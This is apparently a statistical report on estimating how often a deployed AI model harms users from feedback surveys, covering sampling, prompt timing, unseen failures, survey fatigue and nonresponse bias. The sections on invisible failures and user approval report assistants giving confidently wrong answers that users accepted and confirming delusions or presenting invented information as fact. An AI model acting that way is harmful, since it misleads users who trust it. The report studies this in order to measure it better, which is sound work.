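| Ratings per user | What 1,000 ratings are worth if *ρ* = 0.05 | What they are worth if *ρ* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
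| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 833 | 455 |
| 10 | 690 | 270 |
| 20 | 513 | 149 |

One user's ratings carry at most as much information as 1/*ρ* independent ratings, where *ρ* is the correlation between ratings from the same user. At a correlation of 0.3, that limit is 3.3, no matter how many times the operator asks. With two million users a week, the operator has no reason to ask anyone twice for the sake of precision, even if frequent prompts don't tire people.

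For a rare harm, the correlation is roughly the chance that another of a user's conversations is harmful, given that one already was. If the harm occurs at random, that chance is close to 1 in 1,000 and clustering hardly matters. If it mostly affects a few people who keep asking about the same illness, the chance could well be 30%, and five reports from one of them shouldn't count as five separate pieces of evidence. Clustering affects random samples of logs less, because a sample of 10,000 conversations out of a million will seldom include many from the same person.

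Surveying the same people again helps measure change. If the operator surveys the same 1,000 users before and after a release, each person's rating habits largely cancel out. If the correlation between users' ratings in the two surveys is 0.3, the variance of the estimated change is 30% lower than with two separate groups of 1,000.

Estimating the share of *users* harmed requires a different design. Dobi and colleagues suggest sampling users first and then sampling what each user saw, but they leave the details to future work. For an assistant, sampling one conversation per user isn't enough, because a user counts as harmed if any of the week's conversations went wrong.

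### Choosing the moment to ask

Reviewers can read last night's logs in the morning, so when they work needn't affect what they sample. The timing of a prompt, however, determines who can answer it and what they have experienced by then. The figures below are invented, as are those for the assistant itself.

*Time of day.* Suppose that 150,000 of the day's conversations take place at night and contain 400 of the 1,000 harms, perhaps because people who are ill at 3 a.m. can't ring their doctor. An operator who sends no prompts at night, out of courtesy, will measure a rate of 0.07% instead of 0.1%, even if every user answers correctly. Weighting can't correct this, because night-time conversations have no chance of selection. The operator could include them by sending their prompts the next morning. An international operator also has to use each user's local time, since noon in London is the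 middle of the night in Los Angeles.

*Mid-session.* A question during the conversation reaches people who will later close the app without warning, but it comes too early for some harms. If each harmful conversation has ten replies, one of them harmful, a question after the fifth reply comes before half of the harms, so the measured rate is at most 0.05%. The operator can instead give every reply the same small chance of triggering a question about that reply alone, which measures the rate per reply. With either method, a user who has just answered "Was that advice safe?" may start checking the advice, and the rest of that conversation would then no longer represent ordinary use.

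A prompt at the end of a session lets the user judge the conversation as a whole. But software often detects the end of a conversation only from inactivity, and by then the user has gone. The prompt misses people who leave abruptly, including some who were alarmed by the last reply. In a long session, people may have forgotten an early mistake. If an AI agent works for hours, the user may not have been watching at all.

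*Delayed follow-up.* The share of the advice's consequences that a follow-up survey can capture depends on the delay. Suppose that half of the consequences appear within three days, and half of the remainder in each further three days. A follow-up after one day can then capture 21% of them, and one after a week 80%. Follow-up misses people who used the assistant once and can't be reached, and minor errors that users have forgotten. It can also miss the worst outcomes, because someone in intensive care won't answer a survey. Waiting a week also delays any alarm by a week, so follow-up is better for measuring a level than for detecting a change.

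An operator that can't decide between these moments can assign users to them at random, asking some at the end of a session and others a week later. The groups will be alike on average before anyone answers, so differences in what they report will come from the timing, including its effect on who responds.

### Failures that nobody has seen yet

All these schedules are designed to count harms the operator already knows to look for. A sample can also give some idea of how often the system fails in ways that have not yet appeared. The classic method is the Good–Turing estimator, published in 1953. If many animal species in a sample appear only once, there are probably others that don't appear at all. The estimated chance that the next observation is of a new kind is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of observations. Suppose 10,000 labelled conversations contain ten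 failures, three of which are the only ones of their kind. The estimate is 3 in 10,000, so a system that handles a million conversations a day would have about 300 with a kind of failure that nobody has recorded.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into an upper limit that stays valid however often a developer checks it, so the developer can keep testing until the limit falls below a chosen level. The paper tries the method on 5,001 real sessions with coding agents, in which a language model identified the failures and helped sort them into 538 kinds. The true chance that the next session would show a new kind started at about 15% and slowly fell below 10%. To establish with 95% confidence that it was below 10%, the method needed 3,045 sessions on average, all with correct labels. Using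 a cheaper automatic labeller, with random checks against the correct labels, reduced the number of correct labels needed to 896 but raised the number of sessions to 8,943.

A limit of 10% is 100 times the rate of the harm in the example. Showing that new kinds of failure occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations would take at least 3,000 conversations in which nothing new appeared. The method also assumes that the system doesn't change and that the mix of tasks either stays the same or shifts in a known way. After release, users bring tasks that nobody planned for and the operator replaces the model, so the limit would no longer be valid when the operator most needed it.

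Williams and colleagues used a model to search about 700,000 of GPT-5.4's replies for new kinds of misbehaviour and found none. They conclude that no new kind occurred in more than about 1 in 35,000 replies, assuming the search would have found any kind that appeared at least ten times. Within that limit, an assistant that writes ten million replies a day could still produce more than 280 failures of an unknown kind every day.

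These limits apply to how often new failures occur, not how severe they are. Li and colleagues point out that if the damage from a failure has no upper limit, no amount of sampling can limit the expected damage from unseen failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of an assistant that has a million conversations a day and fails catastrophically in one of every 10 million. Such a failure would occur once every ten days on average, so an operator who read every conversation from one day would have only about a 10% chance of seeing one.

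## Why response rates fall over time

Operators limit how often they prompt each user because they expect people to tire of being asked. Most of the evidence on whether people do comes from experience sampling studies in psychology. The share of prompts that a person answers, called *compliance*, usually falls over the days or weeks of a study. *Compliance Trends in a 14-Week Ecological Momentary Assessment Study* (Howard and Lamb, 2023) cites a pooled analysis of ten short studies in which compliance dropped from 83% on the first day to 73% on the fifth.

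Users can disengage in several ways, and only some of them lower the response rate.

| What the user does | Effect on the response rate | What the operator can look for |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves for good | Falls | No further answers, however many prompts follow |
| Skips single prompts | Falls | Longer and longer gaps between answers |
| Answers carelessly | None | Very fast answers, the same answer every time, failed check questions |
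| Uses the scale differently | None | A new rating for an example the user has rated before |

An operator who tracks only the response rate will miss careless answers and changes in how people use the scale. The rate can even rise when users click through a survey instead of dismissing it.

### Steady and fading users

A simple model gives the chance that a user answers the *t*-th prompt:

*p*(*t*) = *a* × [(1 − *d*)(1 − *f*)]ᵗ⁻¹

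Here *a* is the chance that a user answers the first prompt, and *d* is the chance that a user leaves for good after each prompt. Users who stay may also become less willing to answer, and *f* is the fraction by which their chance of answering falls from one prompt to the next.

Suppose all users have a 60% chance of answering the first prompt. Half are steady, with *d* and *f* both zero. The other half have a 20% chance of leaving after each prompt.

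| Prompt | Steady users who answer | Fading users who answer | Overall response rate | Share of answers from fading users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% | 50% |
| 2 | 60% | 48% | 54% | 44% |
| 5 | 60% | 25% | 42% | 29% |
| 10 | 60% | 8% | 34% | 12% |
| 20 | 60% | 1% | 30% | 1% |

The overall rate falls quickly as the fading users stop answering, then levels off near 30%, with nearly all the answers coming from the other half of users. An operator might conclude from the levelling off that users have got used to the prompts, although no user in this example has.

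The response rate can fall along the same curve whether some users turn surveys off or those users stay but each becomes 20% less likely to answer after every prompt. An operator needs to know which is happening, because a better-timed prompt may persuade someone who skips surveys to answer but can't reach someone who has turned them off. Only individual users' histories can show the difference. The operator should also compare response rates for users' first and tenth prompts rather than for this month and last month, since a steady supply of new users can keep the monthly rate level even while every existing user answers less often.

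### Fourteen weekends of text messages

Howard and Lamb studied 196 students at a Canadian university who had agreed to report on their drinking. Each weekend for 14 weeks, they received 13 text messages asking them to complete a survey, and earned a dollar for each survey they completed. Compliance fell from 88.9% in the first week to 70% in the last.

| Share of surveys completed over the whole study | Students | Average change per week, in percentage points |
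|---|---|---|
| Over 90% | 56 | −0.30 |
| 75% to 89% | 62 | −0.81 |
| 50% to 74% | 49 | −1.83 |
| Under 50% | 29 | −3.13 |

Some of this pattern is automatic, because anyone who stops answering ends up with a low total. But students in the 50% to 74% group began much like the students above them, completing about 90% of their surveys in the first week, and completed only 51% in the last week. The two lower groups made up 40% of the students and account for almost three-quarters of the fall in the overall response rate. This resembles the mix in the example, though here response rates fell at a range of speeds.

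Howard and Lamb could not predict whose response rates would fall. The four groups did not differ significantly in gender, parents' education, personality, mental health or substance use. Even average conscientiousness was nearly identical. They also describe an earlier study in which students carried audio recorders so that researchers could hear what was happening around the time of each prompt. A model based on how often each student answered overall correctly identified only 21% of the missing reports, and adding personality and the recorded context did not help.

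The headline figures understate the decline because students who didn't respond got up to two reminders. In the first week, 83.9% of completed surveys needed no reminder, compared with 67.4% in the last. Multiplying these shares by compliance suggests that students answered about 75% of prompts without a reminder in the first week and 47% in the last. These rates are a more useful comparison for a pop-up that appears only once.

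### Skipping before leaving

*Evaluating Declines in Compliance With Ecological Momentary Assessment* (Tonkin, Gass and colleagues, 2023) followed 257 daily smokers for nine weeks during a trial of a drug to help them quit. Every day the smokers received one scheduled morning survey and four surveys at random times, and earned a dollar for each one they completed. At first they completed 86% of the morning surveys and 58% of the random ones. Compliance then fell by about 2 percentage points a week for morning surveys and 1 point a week for random ones.

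The smokers had three hours around their usual waking time to answer the morning survey, but only 15 minutes to start a random survey. A longer window would probably raise compliance with random surveys, as the team notes, but it would also let people wait for a calmer moment, so their answers would no longer describe a random moment.

Thirty of the smokers left the study during the nine weeks. The team dropped them from the calculation once they left instead of counting their later surveys as unanswered, so the weekly declines describe only people still taking part. Before these 30 left, their compliance fell by 10 points a week for morning surveys and 7 points for random ones, compared with 2 points and about half a point among those who stayed. For random surveys, the 12% who later left therefore contributed more to the weekly fall while they were taking part (0.12 × 7 ≈ 0.8 points) than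 the 88% who stayed (0.88 × 0.5 ≈ 0.4 points).

A rapid increase in skipped surveys may be a warning that someone is about to leave the trial. Tonkin and colleagues suggest using it to decide who needs extra support. People may have left because the surveys were too burdensome, or because they had lost interest in both the surveys and the treatment.

Among the smokers, unlike the students, the fall in compliance differed predictably by age and work status. Compliance fell by 3.4 points a week at age 44 but by 1.5 points at age 64. For random surveys, it fell by 2 points a week among people in full-time work and hardly changed among everyone else, which fits with people skipping prompts when they are busy. The students were all 25 or younger, so their study could not have found a difference between middle-aged and older people.

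### More prompts or longer questionnaires

If burden makes people stop answering, more prompts and longer questionnaires should both lower compliance, but comparing existing studies is a poor way to test this. *Compliance With Mobile Ecological Momentary Assessment Protocols in Children and Adolescents* (Wen, Schneider and colleagues, 2017) pooled 36 studies of young people. In studies of the general population, average compliance was 91.7% with two or three prompts a day and 75.0% with six or more. In studies of patients, it was 73.5% with two or three and 89.3% with six or more. The studies probably differed in many other ways too. People who dislike interruptions may also avoid signing up for demanding studies, which would hide the effect of burden.

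Experiments avoid this problem by assigning people to schedules at random after they sign up. In *The effects of sampling frequency and questionnaire length* (Eisele, Vachon and colleagues), 163 students received three, six or nine prompts a day for two weeks, each with 30 or 60 questions. *The effects of assessment intensity on participant burden* (Hasselhorn, Ottenstein and Lischetzke, 2021) reports two experiments. In one, 313 students received three or nine prompts a day for a week. In the other, 282 students answered 33 or 82 questions three times a day for two weeks.

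| Experiment | What varied | Burden that students reported | Share of prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eisele and colleagues | 3, 6 or 9 prompts a day | No clear change | No clear change |
| Eisele and colleagues | 30 or 60 questions | Higher with 60 | Lower with 60 |
| Hasselhorn and colleagues | 3 or 9 prompts a day | Higher with 9 | No clear change |
| Hasselhorn and colleagues | 33 or 82 questions | No clear change | No clear change |

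Both teams found that prompting people more often did not lower compliance. Eisele and colleagues describe four earlier experiments, with 85 to 162 people each, that had the same result. In one, patients with chronic pain felt more burdened when they received more prompts, but answered just as large a share. People can evidently find prompts burdensome and still answer them, at least for a week or two.

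Higher pay may have offset the burden of extra prompts in the study by Eisele and colleagues, who paid students 40 euros for three prompts a day and 80 euros for nine. Hasselhorn and colleagues paid both groups the same, and made this fair by swapping the groups' schedules after the first week. They still found that the schedule had no effect on compliance, so pay is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Eisele and colleagues could also have missed a modest effect, because they chose their sample size to detect drops of 10 percentage points from one schedule to the next.

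Experiments on survey length have had conflicting results. A tedious task may matter more than the number of questions. Howard and Lamb's morning survey had up to 45 questions and the highest compliance of the day. Their midday survey had only nine questions, followed by a repetitive reaction test. Its compliance was the lowest and fell about twice as fast as that of the other surveys. The midday survey also came at a busy time and had a shorter response window than the morning one, so the test may not be the only cause.

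Pop-up surveys in AI products often have a single question, far fewer than in either experiment. The closest evidence is a 33-person pilot study that Eisele and colleagues cite. People who answered one question at a time on a smartwatch had higher compliance than those who answered six at a time on a phone. But the groups also differed in device and number of prompts, so the pilot can't show whether the shorter questionnaire raised compliance.

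### Weeks or prompts

Compliance falls over time within individual studies, yet meta-analyses find little or no difference between long studies and short ones. Howard and Lamb point out that only seven of the several hundred studies in the largest meta-analysis lasted longer than 30 days. Long studies may also attract more committed volunteers. Comparisons within a study are better evidence of how compliance changes over time, because they follow the same people.

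That decline could depend on how many prompts people have received or on how long they have been taking part. In a single study with a fixed schedule, the two increase together. In the experiments on frequency, a student with nine prompts a day had received 126 after two weeks, and a student with three had received 42, but the first group did not answer a clearly smaller share. It should have if each prompt wore people down by a fixed amount. Time in the study may therefore matter more than the number of prompts, perhaps because the novelty wears off or people learn to ignore the alert.

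If so, the *t* in the model should count weeks instead of prompts, and spacing prompts further apart would preserve the response rate less than operators hope. But the evidence comes from people who had agreed to at least one prompt a day. It is unknown whether the same pattern holds for one prompt a month.

### What payment changes

Compliance is somewhat higher in studies that pay participants. Howard and Lamb cite meta-analytic averages of 82.2% for studies that paid money, 77.5% for those offering other rewards and 76.2% for those offering none. Payment isn't essential for a short study. In *Ecological momentary assessment*, a meta-analysis by Wrzus and Neubauer (2022), half of the studies without incentives exceeded 80% compliance, but none of those lasted more than 28 days and most took a week or less.

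Payment seems to matter more over longer periods. Howard and Lamb describe three groups of students studied for 35 to 62 days. Compliance averaged 76.7% in the group that earned money, 71.4% in the group that could receive a prize, and 32.8% in the group that got only course credit. It also fell fastest in the course-credit group. The groups were separate samples, so they may have differed in more than their rewards.

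Small extras on top of regular pay did not visibly improve compliance. Howard and Lamb gave every student still enrolled an unannounced $5 bonus after about five weeks and another after ten. Compliance fell from 84.0% to 81.1% around the first bonus and from 76.0% to 75.0% around the second. There was no comparison group without bonuses, so the bonuses might still have slowed an existing decline. Howard and Lamb also held draws for $25 gift cards. Winners completed 76.7% of surveys in the week before they won and 73.7% in the week after, a drop that was significant even after adjusting for the general decline.

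The evidence that regular pay raises compliance is fairly good, though it comes mostly from comparisons between studies. The case for occasional bonuses is weak. An operator who pays for ratings would also have to consider whether payment attracts people who will click anything to get the money.

### Careless answers and shifting scales

*Intensive, Repeated Self-Report Measures* (Stone, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that the answers themselves can change over repeated prompts. Among 706 adults who received up to 42 prompts in a week, the time taken to complete a survey fell by 32%, with most of the drop over the first nine prompts. Faster answers can simply reflect practice, but in another study the share of answers fast enough to suggest carelessness rose from 3% to 8% over 49 prompts. Stone and colleagues stress that not every study shows such changes.

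When an operator asks users about a rare harm, mistaken reports already outnumber real ones, and careless answers can add more. In the earlier example with 10,000 users, about 100 reported dangerous advice by mistake. If 8% of users also picked "yes" or "no" at random, they would add about 400 false reports. If those users instead always picked "no" because it closes the survey, they would add no false reports but would hide 8% of the real cases, assuming that carelessness is unrelated to harm.

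Researchers disagree about whether frequent prompts make people careless. In *Investigating the effect of experience sampling study design*, Ulitzsch, Viechtbauer and colleagues (2025) identified careless answers from the time people spent on each screen. According to a seminar abstract from CREATE, a research centre at the University of Oslo, they found that more prompts a day raised the share of careless answers and made it rise faster over the days of the study, while longer questionnaires had no effect. People might therefore answer frequent prompts with less attention instead of skipping them, which compliance figures alone would not show. But Hasselhorn's dissertation, *The effects of design choices in ambulatory assessment studies*, found no effect of frequency on careless answers.

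Carelessness also comes in stretches. *Investigating dynamics in attentive and inattentive responding together with their contextual correlates* classified about 8% of observations as careless. A careless person had a 91% chance of still being careless at the next prompt if they found the prompts too frequent, and a 63% chance if they didn't. If these chances stayed constant, the stretches would last about 11 prompts (1/0.09) and 3 prompts (1/0.37) on average. People who found the prompts too frequent were less likely to become careless, with a chance of 1% per prompt compared with 4% for the others. These rounded figures imply that both groups would be careless roughly a tenth of the time in the long run. An operator who finds one careless answer from a user who finds the prompts too frequent should be wary of that user's next several answers.

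People who still read every question may change how they answer. Stone and colleagues describe *initial elevation*, in which people report more of something, such as bad moods, at the start of a study than later, with no apparent reason for a change. Four studies found small to medium effects, though some other evidence conflicts with them. People can also come to interpret a question differently. After repeated exposure to an anxiety questionnaire, people seemed to need to feel more anxious before they would agree that they had anxiety. A strong experience can also change how people use the rating scale. A user who once received advice that nearly put them in hospital may rate later, smaller errors as milder than they would have before.

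All three could make reports of harm decline while the assistant stays the same. To check for this, an operator could randomly assign some users to get their first survey in January and others in March. In March both groups rate the same assistant, so a gap between their ratings can't come from a change in the assistant. It could still come from differences in who has stopped answering, so the operator would also need to compare the two groups' response rates.

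### Users who never signed up

These studies followed people who had agreed to take part. Howard and Lamb invited 239 students to the phone stage of their study, and 196 enrolled. The 43 who didn't enrol differed from the participants on six of 21 characteristics, including life satisfaction and extraversion. Chance alone would typically produce about one such difference. Tonkin and colleagues required smokers to complete at least 40% of morning surveys in the first week, and excluded eight people who missed the minimum requirements twice.

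Unlike a study, an AI product can prompt people who never agreed to take part. In a meta-analysis of studies of young people, Drexl and co-authors separate acceptance, meaning whether people agree to take part, from compliance and retention. When an operator prompts everyone, people who would have refused a study count as nonresponders from the first prompt, so the starting response rate is likely to be well below the 58% for random prompts among smokers paid to take part in a study. Pop-ups also appear while people are busy with something else on the same screen. Howard and Lamb cite a study in which people with low compliance were more likely to answer if they were not already using their phone when the prompt arrived.

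It is harder to predict whether the rate would then fall as it did in the studies. Under Kapa's rule of at most one survey every 30 days, even a heavy user would see fewer surveys in a year than Howard and Lamb's students received in a weekend, which might prevent fatigue. But users have no obligation to the operator, receive no pay and have no researcher to remind them, so they could start ignoring surveys after the first.

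The response rate also becomes misleading when users abandon the product, because they no longer receive surveys. Suppose 1,000 users get a survey. Half have a 20% chance of answering and half have a 5% chance, so the operator can expect 125 answers, a rate of 12.5%. If the users with a 5% chance then abandon the product, the next survey reaches 500 users and should draw about 100 answers. The response rate rises to 20%, even though the operator has lost half its users and a fifth of its answers.

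The prediction from the NIST workshops that pop-up surveys would get answers only from unhappy people, if from anyone, is an anonymous comment in Rao and colleagues' notes, not a measurement. It covers two possibilities that need different remedies. If users ignore surveys regardless of their experience, the operator mainly needs to send more, but if only unhappy users answer, sending more will produce more answers with the same skew. Rao and colleagues list as an open question for the field how to reduce the monitoring burden on users.

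An operator can measure how response rates fall in its own product more precisely than psychologists can in a study of a few hundred people. It could randomly assign new users to a survey every 30 days or every 90, and to one question or five, then compare response rates by number of survey prompts received and by weeks since the first prompt. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between response rates of 10% and 9%, it would need about 13,500 users in each group, a small fraction of the two million weekly users in the example. The operator should keep users who abandon the product in the analysis, and report separately how many left and how many stayed but stopped answering.

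## How missing responses distort the measured rate of rare harm

If users who experienced a harm are more likely or less likely to respond than other users, the measured rate of harm will be wrong no matter how many people the operator asks. When the harm is rare, the size of the error is easy to calculate.

### The relative response rate

Suppose 1,000 of the day's million conversations are harmful. The operator asks for a rating after each conversation, and everyone who answers labels their conversation correctly. Users answer after 5% of harmless conversations but only 2% of harmful ones, so the operator receives 49,950 answers about harmless conversations and 20 about harmful ones. The measured rate is 20 in 49,970, or 0.4 per 1,000, when the true rate is 1.0 per 1,000.

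If the harm makes people angry and they answer after 15% of harmful conversations, the operator receives 150 reports among 50,100 answers, a measured rate of 3.0 per 1,000.

To get the general result, call the true prevalence *p*, the response rate after harmful conversations *a*₁ and the response rate after harmless ones *a*₀. Then

measured rate = *p* *a*₁/(*p* *a*₁ + (1 − *p*) *a*₀)

Dividing the top and bottom by *a*₀, and writing *R* for the relative response rate *a*₁/*a*₀, gives

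measured rate = *pR*/(1 − *p* + *pR*)

For a rare harm, the denominator is very close to 1, so

measured rate ≈ *p* × *R*

In the example, *R* is 0.4 when harmed users hold back and 3 when they are angry. Response rates affect the measured harm rate only through this ratio. If a better prompt raised the response rate from 2% to 20% among harmed users and from 5% to 50% among everyone else, the operator would have ten times as many answers and still measure 0.4 per 1,000.

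The error is proportionally smaller for common outcomes.

| True prevalence | Measured if *R* = 0.4 | Measured if *R* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 29% | 75% |
| 10% | 4.3% | 25% |
| 1% | 0.40% | 2.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.04% | 0.30% |

Uneven response rates therefore distort an estimate of how often the assistant endangers users more than they distort a survey of whether users like it.

### The survey formula

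Survey statisticians have a more general version of this result, which allows every unit its own chance of a response. *Against All Odds*, a paper on how well probability samples withstand falling response rates, traces it to work that Bethlehem published in 1988:

bias ≈ (covariance of outcome and chance of response)/(average chance of response)

The covariance is negative if harmful conversations are less likely to get a response than harmless ones, positive if they are more likely, and zero if they are equally likely. With two groups, it equals *p*(1 − *p*)(*a*₁ − *a*₀). When harmed users respond less often, the covariance is 0.001 × 0.999 × (−0.03), or about −0.00003. Dividing by the average response rate of 0.04997 gives −0.0006, or −0.6 per 1,000, which is the measured rate of 0.4 minus the true rate of 1.0.

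Operators can observe the denominator, which is the overall response rate, but they can infer almost nothing about the covariance from it. The overall response rate is 4.997% when harmed users are reluctant to respond and 5.010% when anger makes them more likely to respond. A dashboard would show 5.0% in both cases, even though the measured rate of harm is 7.5 times as high in the second.

### More answers around the wrong number

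Someone might hope that 50,000 answers a day would be enough to outweigh a small imbalance. Meng (2018), in *Statistical paradises and paradoxes in big data (I)*, showed why they are not. He wrote the error of an average as the product of three factors, which a seminar notice from Stockholm University lists as data quality, data quantity and problem difficulty:

error = *ρ* × √((1 − *f*)/*f*) × *σ*

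Here *ρ* is the correlation between whether a unit responded and its outcome, *f* is the share of units that responded, and *σ* is the standard deviation of the outcome. When harmed users are less likely to respond, the three factors are about −0.0044, 4.4 and 0.032, and their product is again −0.0006.

A rare harm cannot produce a large negative correlation, so a correlation as small as −0.0044 can still matter. Even if no harmed user ever answered, making the measured rate zero, the correlation would be only about −0.007.

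In a survey about the 2016 US presidential election, Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between responding and supporting Donald Trump. With that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, have the same typical error as a simple random sample of about 400. By the same reasoning, the 49,970 answers about the assistant have the same typical error as a simple random sample of about 2,700 labels.

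Collecting more answers narrows the interval without moving it towards the truth.

| Answers | Reports of harm, on average | Measured rate, per 1,000 | 95% interval, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.05 to 1.4 |
| 50,000 (one day) | 20 | 0.4 | 0.24 to 0.62 |
| 350,000 (one week) | 140 | 0.4 | 0.34 to 0.47 |

Only the interval from the smallest sample contains the true rate of 1.0. Meng uses the term "big data paradox" for the way more data from a biased sample makes us more confident in a wrong estimate.

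The bias relative to the standard error of a simple random sample also grows with the square root of the population size, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *The law of large populations*, an abstract of a talk on Meng's argument. In the example, the bias is more than four times that standard error. With 100 million conversations a day and the same response rates, the bias would still be 0.6 per 1,000, but more than 40 times the standard error.

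### Trends that are not real

An operator that only wants to know whether harm is rising can accept a biased estimate of the rate if *R* stays the same, because the measured rate then doubles when the true rate doubles. But *R* can change as users tire of surveys.

Suppose that, over several months, the response rate after harmless conversations halves to 2.5% because contented users have nothing new to report. Harmed users still answer 2% of the time. The operator receives 20 reports of harm among 24,995 answers, so the measured rate doubles to 0.8 per 1,000. A CUSUM chart would eventually raise an alarm, as it would for a real increase.

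| What happens | Harmful conversations a day | Response rate, harmful | Response rate, harmless | Measured rate, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 2% | 5% | 0.4 |
| Contented users tire of the survey | 1,000 | 2% | 2.5% | 0.8 |
| A new prompt attracts contented users | 1,000 | 2% | 10% | 0.2 |
| Harm doubles and harmed users tire | 2,000 | 1% | 5% | 0.4 |

The operator can avoid some of these errors by dividing the reports of harm by the number of conversations it asked about instead of the number of answers. Whether contented users respond then has no effect on the measured rate, which stays at 20 per million in the first three rows. But it also stays at 20 per million in the last row, where the actual harm has doubled.

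### Why harmed users stay silent or complain

Some harmed users leave before a prompt or follow-up can reach them. Others may be too ashamed to report the harm, for example if they lost money on the assistant's advice. Anger makes harmed users more likely to respond, and can push *R* well above 1.

Users who didn't notice the harm, or who liked the output, may skip the survey or give the wrong label. The formula then needs another factor, the share of harmed respondents who recognise the harm. If that share is half, the measured rate falls from 0.4 to 0.2 per 1,000, not counting mistaken reports from other users.

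Because these reasons apply to some harms more than others, *R* varies by type of harm. Suppose that 500 of the 1,000 harmful conversations contain an insult, which 15% of users report, and 500 contain a wrong dose, which 2% report. The operator receives 75 reports of insults and ten of wrong doses. The combined rate of 1.7 per 1,000 is not wildly wrong, but insults appear to be 7.5 times as common as wrong doses. An operator that fixed the most reported problem first would fix insults before wrong doses, which are more dangerous.

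To measure *R* directly, the operator would need labels for conversations whose users gave no feedback. Two studies from 2026 used models to label conversations regardless of users' opinions of them, and provide some evidence about what users notice and what they approve of.

### Failures that users never mention

Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, analysed 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. WildChat's users got free access to ChatGPT and in return let researchers publish their conversations without their names. Three models tagged each conversation for 63 signals, such as a factual error or a frustrated user. Claude Opus 4.6 then used these signals to label whether the conversation had failed and whether the user had reacted.

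Of 62,557 conversations classified as failures, the user visibly reacted to what went wrong in 12%, gave no sign of a problem in 79%, and reacted to some failures but not others in 9%. In the most common pattern, the user stopped writing with the problem unsolved. In another common pattern, which Potts and Sudhof call the confidence trap, the assistant gave a wrong answer with complete certainty and the user accepted it.

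The 79% figure overstates how often people overlook failures. In 63% of the sampled conversations, the user wrote only one message, which could not contain a reaction because it came before any reply. The more informative figure is 50%, the share of failures without any sign from the user in conversations with more than one user message.

Potts and Sudhof also had four newer models answer 2,000 of the one-message prompts. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, and the large majority of the remaining failures were again invisible. The fall is good evidence of progress, but the users who wrote the prompts never saw the new answers, so the test can't show whether people have become better at noticing failures.

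The labels have weaknesses too. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 agreed on 94% of decisions about failures when both worked from the same list of signals, but on 86% when they read the conversations themselves. Sharing the list may explain some of the higher agreement. Many of the failures were also minor, such as an answer that missed part of a request.

Given the 50% figure, an operator who relies on complaints will probably miss much of what goes wrong, and more of it in some fields than in others. Visible failures were most over-represented in software development, where users can run the code and see it fail, whereas people who ask about their health usually have no similar way to test the answer. The 50% is not an estimate of *R*, because a user who doesn't complain in the chat might still answer a survey.

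### When users approve of the harm

Sharma and colleagues checked 1.5 million Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 for distorted beliefs, value judgements and actions. Claude Haiku 4.5 screened out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest from "none" to "severe". A conversation counts as severe for beliefs if the assistant confirms a delusion or presents invented information as fact.

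To see how users rated such conversations, the team used a separate set of more than 500,000 with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

| What the conversation could distort | Severe potential | Signs that it happened | Thumbs-up rate, moderate or severe potential | Thumbs-up rate, signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgements | 1 in 2,100 | None found | Above average | Below average |
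| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 | Above average | Below average |

The severe rates are close to the rate of 1 in 1,000 in this report's example, and they vary greatly by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for harm, compared with under 1% for software development. Users showed severe signs of vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, in about 1 in 300 conversations.

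The rates are approximate. The screening step kept almost 90% of the relevant conversations in a validation test. Over 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human rating, but this figure counts a "moderate" case rated "severe" as a match. For an outcome this rare, such errors could change the severe rate considerably.

Users' approval reversed when a conversation contained signs that they had acted against their own values or adopted value judgements that were not really theirs. These signs often included regret, which strengthens the case for a delayed follow-up. But users who had come to believe something false, and sometimes acted on it, still rated their conversations above average. A later survey would probably not reveal that harm either, because these users still didn't recognise it.

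The model labelled every conversation it received, but signs of actual harm were visible only if the user mentioned them in the same conversation. Sharma and colleagues therefore treat these rates as likely lower bounds.

The thumbs-up rates cover only conversations that users chose to rate. They show that many users approved of potentially harmful conversations, but not whether such conversations were more or less likely to be rated. In its summary of the study, Anthropic warns that people who give feedback may differ from other users, and that the ratings probably over-represent very good and very bad conversations.

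This matters most for the study's finding about change over time. The team had to use rated conversations because Anthropic keeps them longer than ordinary ones. Among these, the share with moderate or severe potential for harm rose between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025. That increase roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but the release alone would not fully explain the rise, which continued gradually over several months.

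The rise could be real, or it could be a false trend like the one in the example. As models improve, users have fewer basic failures to complain about, so other kinds of feedback make up a larger share of the total. Suppose users rate 10,000 conversations in a month, 6,000 of them to complain about basic failures, and 200 of the other 4,000 are potentially harmful. If a better model halves the complaints, the potentially harmful share rises from 2.0% to 2.9%, although the number of such conversations is still 200.

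Sharma and colleagues checked whether a shift towards riskier topics explained the rise in potential harm. Those topics did become more common, but the rate of potential harm also rose within them, so the shift can't be the whole explanation. A change in who gives feedback could still have contributed, because complaints about basic failures could have declined in those topics too. Users may also have become more willing to discuss personal problems. Sharma and colleagues do not attribute the rise to any single cause.

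Labelling a random sample of all conversations each month, before deleting them, would have removed the effect of who chooses to give feedback. The operator would still have to separate changes in the model from changes in what people ask it.

### When a low response rate does little damage

Survey researchers have good evidence that a low response rate need not produce a large bias. *The impact of nonresponse rates on nonresponse bias* (Groves and Peytcheva, 2008) pooled 59 studies designed to measure this bias. According to a review by the US National Academies, it found very little correlation between the share of people who did not respond and the size of the bias.

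This follows from the formula, in which the response rate is only the denominator. A survey with a 5% response rate has no bias if the covariance is zero. An operator could reasonably stop worrying about the 5% and instead find out whether harmed users respond at a different rate from other users.

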